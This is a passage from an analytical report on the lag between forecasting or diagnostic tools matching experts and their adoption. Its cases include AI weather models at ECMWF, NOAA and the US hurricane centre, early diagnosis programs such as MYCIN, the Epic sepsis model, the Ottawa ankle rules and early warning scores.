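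Tropical cyclones showed the problem most clearly. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2025 the AIFS underestimated cyclones' maximum winds by almost 29 knots on average. For storms that strengthened very quickly, its error was around 70 knots. A service that took its 2025 hurricane warnings straight from the AIFS would have had good track forecasts but dangerously underestimated the storms' strength. A second, smaller system, trained on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the AIFS's errors, cut the average underestimate for the 2025 storms to about 2 knots. It was still a prototype in August 2026.

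### The American weather service

NOAA launched three AI models on 17 December 2025. The first, the AI Global Forecast System, uses up to 99.7% less computing than its physics-based counterpart and makes smaller errors on cyclone tracks several days ahead, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The second, an ensemble, adds 18 to 24 hours of skill over the physics-based ensemble, according to NOAA's release, carried in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The third combines the members of both ensembles, and in initial tests it consistently beat either one alone. These are NOAA's own early results, but the last one suggests that the two ensembles make somewhat different mistakes, since a blend could not otherwise beat both.

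NOAA built these models by starting from GraphCast, using the weights DeepMind had already trained on ECMWF's data, and continuing the training on its own recent analyses.

### DeepMind's model at the hurricane centre

The National Hurricane Center in Miami issues the official American forecasts of where a storm will go and how strong it will be. Its established method is for experienced forecasters to consult many models. In 2025, under a research agreement with NOAA, Google began supplying them with cyclone forecasts from a DeepMind model in near real time. As the season started, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, described 2025 in FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool* as a year for evaluating AI guidance. Forecasters were using the guidance in operations before the season ended.

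Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, scored the season. They compared every method on the same set of forecasts and used only guidance that forecasters could have had in time. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast that ignores the current state of the atmosphere. These are the average errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles for the track and in knots for maximum wind:

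| | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Wind, 1 day | Wind, 3 days | Wind, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| ECMWF physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| NOAA physics model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

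DeepMind's track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at three days and slightly higher at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the model beat the official track from two days onwards, by 27% at four days, but its wind forecasts were worse than the official ones throughout. The samples are small, with 59 Atlantic forecasts at five days, and the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms because the model was not yet available.

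The official forecast also no longer measures human judgment alone, because forecasters could see DeepMind's output before issuing it. The table therefore probably understates the model's lead over forecasters working without it. Even with the model's forecast available, forecasters did worse on Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead than they would have done by copying it, though in the model's first season they had little way of knowing that copying it would be more accurate.

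Google DeepMind reports in *WeatherNext* (2026) that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The hurricane centre's track figures support this. ECMWF's physics model had an Atlantic error of 65.2 miles at two days, close to DeepMind's 66.5 at three. DeepMind trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as global weather data, which probably explains why its wind forecasts avoided the worst of the AIFS's problems. Its researchers do not fully understand how the model predicts intensity so well from data on a 28 km grid.

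DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September its track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days, while its wind errors were about the same. The Atlantic had not yet had a hurricane that year, so those figures are a weak guide to how the model does on the storms that threaten the American east and Gulf coasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that when the first hurricane, Isaias, came in October, conventional models initially forecast a path towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle. The centre's own blend of models did better on the storm's strength.

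### Why the lag was short

Much of what these models needed already existed, whereas forecasters in the 1950s had to wait for a balloon network and computers. The ERA5 weather dataset was open to anyone, so a chip maker or an internet company with no weather stations could train a competitive model on four decades of data.

The scoring system was also in place. The National Hurricane Center (2026) database of forecast errors goes back to 1970, and a new model could join the comparison as soon as it produced forecasts. ECMWF runs models from DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA every day and publishes their scores next to those of the AIFS. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why a model is right makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". Forecasters may have accepted models that nobody can fully explain because they could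 still see how often the models were right.

Learned models also produce the same kind of output as physics-based models, a grid of pressures, winds and temperatures. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology fed AIFS forecasts into its software for correcting the biases of physics-based models. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that the bureau left the software unchanged and that accuracy improved about as much as it does for physics-based models. An agency could therefore try the new forecasts without rebuilding anything downstream. Because a forecast takes minutes on one processor, it could also keep running the old model.

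The effect of outside competition is harder to judge. ECMWF had looked at the idea in 2018 but, by Chantry's dates, began building its own system only after NVIDIA, Huawei and DeepMind had published theirs. This timing is equally consistent with the view that rivals pushed ECMWF to act and the view that it cautiously waited for proof that the method worked, then moved quickly.

NOAA's Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a physics-based model for North America, allows a rough comparison with the agency's AI models. It updates hourly on a 3 km grid that can represent thunderstorms and flash floods. It went live on 3 November 2026 (NOAA, 2026), nearly eleven months after the AI models. *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (Wulfeck, 2026) reports that one of the regional models it replaced had been running since around 2005. NOAA had long experience of scoring both kinds of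 model, so a scoring system cannot by itself explain the speed of the AI launch. The difference had more to do with how much NOAA had to build. *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (CIRES, 2026) describes scientists' work on the regional system's physics, use of observations, workflow and testing. For the AI models, DeepMind had done most of the expensive training. The regional system also does a harder job, since the global AI models cannot represent individual thunderstorms.

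### What physics models and people still do

No weather service in this account has switched off its main global physics model. The AIFS and the IFS start each forecast from the same estimate of the current weather, which draws on around 60 million observations. ECMWF calls its physics-based ensemble "indispensable" for fine detail and for interactions between the air and the rest of the Earth system. It upgraded both the AIFS and the IFS in May 2026.

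People still issue the warnings, and every learned model described here is advisory. Brennan told Meszaros that his forecasters add continuity, because a model's track can swing from one six-hourly run to the next. The anonymous guide for Swedish forecasters gave much the same advice when computer forecasts were new. Lowry gives the recent example of Hurricane Lowell, which approached Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's track errors for the storm were well below the official forecast's, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, on the grounds that officials deciding on an evacuation cannot act on a forecast that changes direction every six hours. The centre's verification tables cannot show whether this is a good trade, because they measure track errors and not what officials do with each forecast.

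## Computer programs for medical diagnosis

In the 1970s, tests showed that computer programs could match specialists at some medical decisions, but hospitals did not adopt them. Forty years later, American hospitals began to rely on prediction software. An outside test of one of the most widely installed programs found that it missed two thirds of the cases it was supposed to catch.

### Bayes' rule and abdominal pain

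In the early 1970s F.T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, led a group that built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. The cause may be appendicitis, which needs an operation, or nothing serious, and doctors often struggle to tell which. The program held figures for how often each symptom occurs in each of seven conditions. A doctor filled in a form in plain English, and the computer combined the figures by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

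P(disease, given the findings) is proportional to P(disease) × P(finding 1, given the disease) × P(finding 2, given the disease) × …

The group tested the program on 304 patients. The two most common diagnoses were appendicitis, with 85 patients, and pain with no apparent cause, with 149. Among these 234 patients, the chance of appendicitis before any examination is 36%. In an example with invented frequencies, the pain has moved to the lower right in 70% of the appendicitis patients and 15% of the others. That gives 59.5 and 22.4 patients, so a patient with this symptom has a 73% chance of appendicitis. If the patient also has a finding that occurs in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, the numbers fall to 35.7 and 4.5, and the chance rises to 89%. This calculation assumes that the findings occur independently within each diagnosis. When two of them tend to occur together, the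 program counts the same evidence twice and gives probabilities that are too extreme.

The 304 patients were emergency admissions to one surgical unit in Leeds in 1971. De Dombal's group entered what the registrar, a mid-level doctor, had found at the first examination, and hid the computer's answer from the doctors treating the patient. The computer's top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor on each case was correct in 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The computer correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It misdiagnosed six patients with unexplained pain as having appendicitis, while the senior doctors misdiagnosed 27 this way.

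That makes 1971 a parity date, but only for one unit, in the department that had built the program.

### What the forms and the feedback did

The Leeds doctors' own performance also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figure rose back towards its old level. The researchers suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and the discipline of recording their findings for a computer.

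*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight centres. The trial compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had forms, small computers and, in some places, feedback on their own results.

| | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
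| Appendix already perforated at operation | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious errors of management | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). Comparing two periods is also weaker than assigning patients or doctors at random, because other things may have changed in between. Adams and colleagues staggered the introduction in four of the centres to guard against this.

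Different groups of doctors in those four centres also received different parts of the package. Paper forms alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%. Forms with a computer raised it to 64.8%, so the forms alone accounted for more than half of that gain. When doctors had feedback as well, every hospital averaged 68% or higher.

The program itself did much worse than in 1971, getting 68.2% right of the 5,739 cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Adams and colleagues pointed out that the 1971 study had relied on registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested a program of the same kind on 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of them, and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. He concluded that such programs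 had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

These results are compatible. Sutton compared the program with doctors, while Adams and colleagues compared doctors who had the program with doctors who did not. A program that is less accurate than its users can still improve their diagnoses if it makes them examine patients more systematically. But a hospital could get much of that benefit from the form, without paying for a computer and someone to run it. The program probably never matched doctors' accuracy outside Leeds, so counting an institutional lag from 1971 would be unfair to hospitals that did not adopt it.

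The other obstacle was the time the system took to use. Of the 76 users who answered a survey after the multicentre trial, 94% thought the system should be more widely available, but 30% said it was time-consuming when they were busy. Where the trial encouraged doctors to get an immediate answer from the computer, they ran it themselves in 44.5% of cases. A research assistant, whom an ordinary hospital would have had to pay for, ran it in another 29.6%.

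### MYCIN's rules

While de Dombal's group counted symptoms, another group at Stanford University tried to write down how experts reason. Their program MYCIN recommended antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It used if-then rules, many with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. A simplified rule might be "If a patient with meningitis had headaches for a week before admission, that is evidence for tuberculosis as the cause."

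*Major Lessons from This Work* describes how MYCIN reasoned backwards. The program started from a possible conclusion, found the rules that would support it, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. It had 120 organisms to choose from. Getting the rules from experts was slow. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, asking them to state everything they knew was useless, so the developers discussed difficult patients with them and had them justify each question and decision.

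In MYCIN's first two formal tests, experts approved of about 75% of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives two reasons why the developers found this hard to interpret. The judges knew they were assessing a computer and may have been stricter with it than with a colleague, and nobody knew how often experts would approve of one another's advice.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a test that dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions in random order, without knowing who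 had written them or that one came from a computer.

The evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, too small to show that it was better, but it clearly performed at the specialists' level. MYCIN's prescriptions always covered the treatable organisms, as did those of three of the five specialists and the treatment the patients had actually received. The other two specialists each failed to do so in one case, as did the fellow and the junior doctor, and the student failed in three.

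Everyone in the test worked from a written summary of the case. It was a fair test of the advice, but it did not reproduce working conditions, because nobody had to collect the facts and type them in while a patient waited.

### Why Stanford never used MYCIN

The developers planned a trial on the wards but never ran it. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* they explain that they expected doctors to reject the program for "mundane reasons". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them by entering laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the machine was busy, one consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so the developers doubted they would go to the trouble.

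Some of the reasons MYCIN was not adopted had more to do with the research group than with doctors. Two of the group's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the program was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested in its shortcomings as computer science. They stopped active work on it in 1978. Within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date, so a hospital that had adopted it would have needed someone to keep updating the rules.

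The role of legal liability is harder to judge. A hospital might reasonably worry about who would be responsible if a computer's advice harmed a patient, and in 1979 Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the questions still open. MYCIN's developers did not include liability in their summary of why they stopped, and the project never got far enough to test whether liability would have hindered adoption.

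MYCIN's developers designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to address the objections to MYCIN. It helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and the Stanford cancer clinic used it on a limited scale from May 1981. Doctors already had to fill in a paper chart by hand for each patient, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a screen that looked like the chart. The program took half an hour to learn and five to seven minutes to use.

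### Subsidies for electronic records

Few hospitals could solve the retyping problem until their records were electronic. In 2009, by one narrow definition, about 9% of American hospitals had at least a basic electronic record. That year Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts the cost of the programme at $27 billion, and Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the hospitals' share at $21 billion.

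Julia Adler-Milstein and her colleagues estimated the effect of subsidies for electronic records by comparing 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the subsidies and by 14.2 afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If adoption at eligible hospitals would have sped up only as much as at ineligible ones without the subsidies, the subsidies added nearly 8 points a year. The comparison is imperfect because the subsidies went to acute-care hospitals and the others did different work, but the gap is large.

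A prediction program inside an electronic record can read test results as they arrive, so nobody has to type anything. The company that sells the record can supply the program too. This removed the barrier that had stopped MYCIN. It also removed a check on bad programs, because doctors will not spend half an hour on a program that gives bad advice, but a score that appears automatically takes no effort from them until the false alarms begin.

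### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognize in time. Epic Systems makes software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

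Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

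The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognize as sepsis, and when. Its inputs also included antibiotics, so it could warn doctors about sepsis they already suspected. When researchers later restricted the model to data from before any treatment or test, it did no better than chance, according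 to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests elsewhere with scores ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not know how well the model would work on its own patients without testing it on them, but many hospitals installed such tools without doing so. Michigan's hospital used the model before anyone had shown that it performed as well as its doctors, so the institutional lag there was negative.

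Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. In the cases it caught, the new version typically raised the alarm 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, depending on the site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the earlier warnings saved lives.

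In August 2025, three years after the better version came out, 95 organizations were using it and more than 100 were still using the old one. A hospital that already has a tool can be as slow to replace it as others were to adopt one.

### A readmission score at Duke

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, cuts payments to hospitals where too many patients return soon after discharge. In November 2017 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using another Epic product, which scores each patient's risk of readmission from 0 to 100 and marks it red, yellow or green. Staff were meant to give patients marked red more follow-up care, but years later many did not know the score existed.

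Sperber (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, describes three workshops in which case managers, therapists and doctors worked out why use of the tool had declined. The threat of penalties had led to training and early use, but then trained staff left, COVID-19 took priority, and managers began pressing for shorter stays, which can work against preventing readmissions. Staff also had little reason of their own to keep using the tool. Readmissions are fairly rare, and the team that discharges a patient often does not see that patient come back, so nobody could tell whether the tool's score had helped.

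The researchers turned this account into a simulation. Penalties alone produced a burst of training and a fall in readmissions, but interest faded as the hospital approached the federal target. Scott Rockart, a co-author, says in Duke University's Fuqua School of Business' *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, "As you succeed, that issue becomes less pressing." Use held up only when the researchers assumed that 3.5 avoided readmissions a month, rather than 100, would convince staff.

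This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on staff recollections at one hospital, without counts of how often anyone consulted the score, and the simulation is based on the same recollections. Some of the decline may also have been harmless. Case managers said that the red flags had taught them which patients to look at more closely, and that they now did so without the flags. In Leeds, by contrast, the doctors' improvement faded once the trial ended.

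### Language models in the clinic

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accept questions in ordinary prose, so a doctor can consult one without waiting for a hospital to install anything. In early 2024 Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners and found that one in five used these tools in clinical practice. Writing up appointments and suggesting possible diagnoses were among the most common uses. These doctors adopted the tools themselves, with little guidance from their employers.

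Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a checker based on an OpenAI model into its electronic records. The checker ran in the background and alerted the clinician only when it detected a likely mistake. In 2025 researchers from Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the checker made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

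Both organizations had an interest in a good result. The reviewers judged written notes, and the checker prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, a problem the Leeds forms also raised. The researchers reported that Penda had to promote the checker actively, not just install it, before its clinicians made good use of it.

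## Bedside decision rules and warning scores

A clinical decision rule is a short list of findings, chosen from data on earlier patients, that a doctor uses to decide whether a patient needs a test or treatment. Doctors and nurses can work out these rules in their heads or on a chart, which avoids most of the practical obstacles that kept diagnostic software like MYCIN off the wards. Even so, only some of them changed what doctors did.

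### The Ottawa ankle rules

Emergency doctors use the best-known bedside decision rule to decide which injured ankles to X-ray. In the early 1990s, Canadian emergency departments X-rayed more than 80% of twisted ankles, though few were broken.

Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient needs an ankle X-ray only if there is pain around the malleoli, the bony bumps on either side of the ankle, and at least one of these findings:

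- tenderness over the last 6 cm of the back edge of the fibula (the thin outer bone of the lower leg) or the tip of the outer bump
- tenderness over the last 6 cm of the back edge of the tibia (the shin bone) or the tip of the inner bump
- inability to take four steps, both just after the injury and in the emergency department

A patient needs a foot X-ray only if there is pain in the middle of the foot and at least one of these findings:

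- tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal, the long bone on the outer edge of the foot
- tenderness over the navicular, a bone on the inner side just in front of the ankle
- inability to take four steps at both times

Suppose a woman of 30 turns her ankle on a kerb. The outer side is swollen and sore, but she hobbled to a taxi and can limp four steps in the emergency department. The doctor presses along the back edge of both ankle bones and on both tips, and none of it hurts. The sore spot is over the ligaments in front of the outer bump. Her midfoot doesn't hurt either, so she goes home without an X-ray. If pressing the fibula 5 cm above its tip had hurt, she would have needed an X-ray. Doctors who check only the tip miss such cases, and this was one of the most common mistakes in the trials.

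### Building and testing a rule

Ian Stiell, an emergency physician in Ottawa, and his colleagues built the Ottawa ankle rules in three stages. In the first, published in 1992, doctors recorded 32 findings for each of 750 patients before seeing the X-ray, and the researchers looked for the smallest combination that picked out every important fracture. A rule fitted to one group of patients usually does worse on the next, so in the second stage, published in 1993, they tested and refined the rules on 1,032 new patients and checked the result on 453 more. In the last stage, they measured whether doctors who had the rules ordered fewer X-rays. An accurate rule can fail this test if doctors ignore it or already do what it recommends.

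A fracture rule's sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture whom it sends for an X-ray, and its specificity is the share of patients without a fracture whom it spares one. Among 1,000 patients, 150 of them with fractures, a rule with 99.4% sensitivity and 40% specificity misses about one fracture and spares 340 patients an X-ray. Loosening it to 94% sensitivity and 60% specificity would spare another 170 patients but miss about eight more fractures. Few doctors would accept an extra missed fracture for every 21 or so X-rays avoided, since an unnecessary X-ray costs little and a missed fracture can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

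*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) covered 2,342 adults at two hospitals. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that introduced the rules and rose by 2% at the other. The rules detected all 93 fractures on which they were tested.

A larger trial, *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995), compared 12,777 adults seen at eight hospitals in the year before the rules were introduced and in a later year when they were in use. The share who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital. Patients without a fracture who had no X-ray left after 54 minutes on average, compared with 87 for those who had one, and their care cost about $90 less. The trial had no control hospitals, but the fall is much too large to be an ordinary year-to-year change.

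The rules were advisory, so doctors could still X-ray patients whom they had judged negative under them. They found six of the second year's 1,090 important fractures this way, and had ordered most of those X-rays because the ankle was badly swollen. Of 2,033 patients followed up by telephone, ten had a fracture that the hospital had missed. All ten healed without lasting effects, so the demand for near-perfect sensitivity comes partly from doctors' fear of missing a fracture, as well as from the harm a miss does.

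### Teaching and publication

The 1995 trial introduced the rules with a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and two posters per department. Any hospital could seemingly have done the same for almost nothing.

Researchers in Ontario tested whether training sessions would lead hospitals to use decision rules for ankle X-rays. Trained experts gave one-hour sessions to staff from 63 hospitals, who liked both the sessions and the rules. At ten of these hospitals, the share of ankle patients who were X-rayed went from 73% before the sessions to 78% after, a change that could be due to chance. At five other hospitals, which had declined the sessions because they were already putting the rules in place themselves, the share fell from 75% to 65%.

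The five hospitals selected themselves, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, much the same lecture had coincided with a large fall in the trial and had no effect at these hospitals. One difference is that Stiell gave the trial's lectures himself. Another is that doctors in the trial were asked to fill in a form for each patient, and they did so for 77% of them, knowing that researchers would read it. The forms probably contributed to the trial's result, as the paper forms for abdominal pain had contributed to results in British hospitals.

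Staff elsewhere could also get results without the inventor present. In a randomised trial of 4,129 patients at five Paris hospitals, meetings and printed materials reduced ankle X-rays.

By 2001 most emergency doctors knew of the Ottawa rules, but use varied widely between countries. Graham, Stiell and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness and use of the Ottawa ankle and knee rules*, surveyed emergency physicians in five countries and received 1,769 replies, a response rate of 57%. In every country except Spain, more than 69% of physicians had heard of the ankle rules. Over 70% in Canada and Britain said they used them frequently, compared with fewer than a third in the United States, France and Spain. American physicians were about as likely to have heard of the rules as Canadian and British physicians, so lack of awareness cannot explain their lower use. They also had the least favourable view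 of decision rules in general. Stiell's group later suggested that private hospitals and fear of lawsuits make such rules harder to introduce in the United States, though the survey did not test that.

These figures are self-reported by doctors and probably too high. A later survey of 74 physicians in Riyadh, described in the trade journal JUCM, found that 96% knew the ankle rules and 70% said they used them, but only 36.5% applied them consistently. Use can also decline. In Ontario, where the rules were developed, the share of ankle patients X-rayed at two emergency departments rose from 64.5% in 2001 to 70.3% in 2007, according to NEJM Clinician.

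If the parity date is 1994, when doctors using the rules found the fractures with fewer X-rays, the institutional lag in Canada and Britain was at most about seven years, far below the 17 years often quoted for medicine. The survey gives no end date for the United States, France or Spain.

### Two trials in the same twelve hospitals

Stiell's group then built two more rules in the same way, one for neck injuries and one for head injuries. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, estimated that Canadian emergency departments saw 185,000 alert, stable patients a year who were at risk of a neck injury, of whom only 0.9% had a fracture. The group derived the neck rule, the Canadian C-Spine Rule, from 8,924 patients and validated it on 8,283 more, with a sensitivity of 99%. They derived the head rule, for deciding who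 needs a CT scan, from 3,121 patients, and it caught every important brain injury in a further 2,707.

The group tested the neck rule and the head rule in cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign the new method to whole hospitals. This design suits a rule that doctors memorise, because they can't forget it when treating patients in a comparison group. The same 12 Canadian hospitals took part in both trials. The six that introduced the neck rule served as the comparison group for the head rule, and vice versa, as Perez, Brehaut and colleagues (2014) explain in *Theory of planned behaviour can help understand processes*.

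*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) and *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw, 2010) report trials that used the same programme, the first for neck injuries and the second for head injuries. Doctors agreed on a policy of following the rule, attended a one-hour session and received pocket cards and posters. Anyone ordering a scan had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it.

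| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging at hospitals with the rule, before and after | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Imaging at comparison hospitals, before and after | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Request forms with the rule filled in | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| Doctors' reading of the rule correct | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Important injuries missed | 0 | 0 |

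The neck rule reduced imaging, and the reduction lasted. In a further year, after the whole programme had been withdrawn and when the hospitals did not know that imaging was still being counted, the imaging rate stayed at 53.1% where the rule had been introduced and rose to 61.7% elsewhere. Head scans increased in both groups, and the difference between the increases could have been due to chance.

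The two rules were put in place in much the same way, though a somewhat lower share of forms was completed for head injuries. The different results must therefore come mostly from the decision itself or from the hospitals. The hospitals could be the reason, because the six that cut neck imaging were not the six that tried to cut head scans. With only six hospitals in each group, a single unusual one can also affect the result a lot, such as the hospital using the head rule where scanning rose to 94%.

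The hospitals may have had little room to reduce scanning. The earlier tests suggested that doctors could safely scan as few as 62.4% of head-injury patients, and the hospitals were already scanning 62.8%. An Australian trial protocol, *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, gives this explanation. It is a good explanation for why scanning didn't fall, but it can't explain a rise of 13 percentage points.

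Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, interviewed eight doctors from the hospitals that had tried the head rule. The doctors trusted the evidence, but they found some of the seven criteria vague or hard to remember, CT scanners were available around the clock, and anxious patients wanted a scan. Most said that pressure to move patients through the department affected their use of the rule, but they disagreed about how. One said a scan freed a bed sooner, while another said it added an hour or two to the stay. Eight volunteers interviewed well after the trial are thin evidence, but their account fits the rise in CT use despite the form. Other doctors said they could get around the form without consequences.

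Perez and colleagues had surveyed doctors at all 12 hospitals before either programme began. For neck injuries, doctors who said they intended to manage patients without imaging ordered fewer images. For head injuries, doctors' intentions did not predict what they ordered, but the sample was much smaller (544 patients against 2,260), so a modest link could have gone undetected. If the result holds, persuading doctors was the wrong approach for head scans, because something other than their opinions determined what they ordered.

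The Canadian CT head rule spread anyway. Six of the eight doctors in Curran's study called it a professional standard, and Morgenstern (2023), in *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, complained that many doctors still used it more than a decade after a trial showed no benefit. His complaint is reasonable, but the trial tested one way of introducing the rule in hospitals that already used CT sparingly, so it is less informative about a department that scans nearly everyone.

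Later studies have not settled how to get clinicians to use such rules. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use*, found 22 studies of five imaging rules, but only five of the studies were randomised. In one randomised trial in Boston, pop-up reminders raised recorded use of the ankle rules from 62% to 93%, but they may have increased the number of ankle X-rays. This suggests that it is easier to get clinicians to record that they consulted a rule than to change their decisions.

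### Early warning scores

British hospitals used early warning scores, which are meant to show when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting dangerously ill. Nurses already measured pulse, breathing and blood pressure several times a day. In 1997 Morgan, Williams and Wright, at a hospital in Norfolk, proposed giving points for how far each of five measurements was from normal and calling for help when the total passed a threshold.

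The National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2012, works the same way with seven items. Suppose an alert patient (0 points) is breathing 22 times a minute (2) without extra oxygen (0) and has an oxygen saturation of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). No single reading is alarming, but the total is 7, which calls for an emergency response. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review.

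The early evidence was slight. The inventors of the 1997 score proposed it as a way to get skilled help to the bedside sooner and did not present it as a tested predictor. In 2001 Christian Subbe and colleagues tested a modified version on 709 emergency medical admissions and found that patients scoring 5 or more had about five times the odds of dying. In 2003 the same group found that deaths had not fallen after a hospital introduced the score. By then many British hospitals had their own versions, with different items and thresholds.

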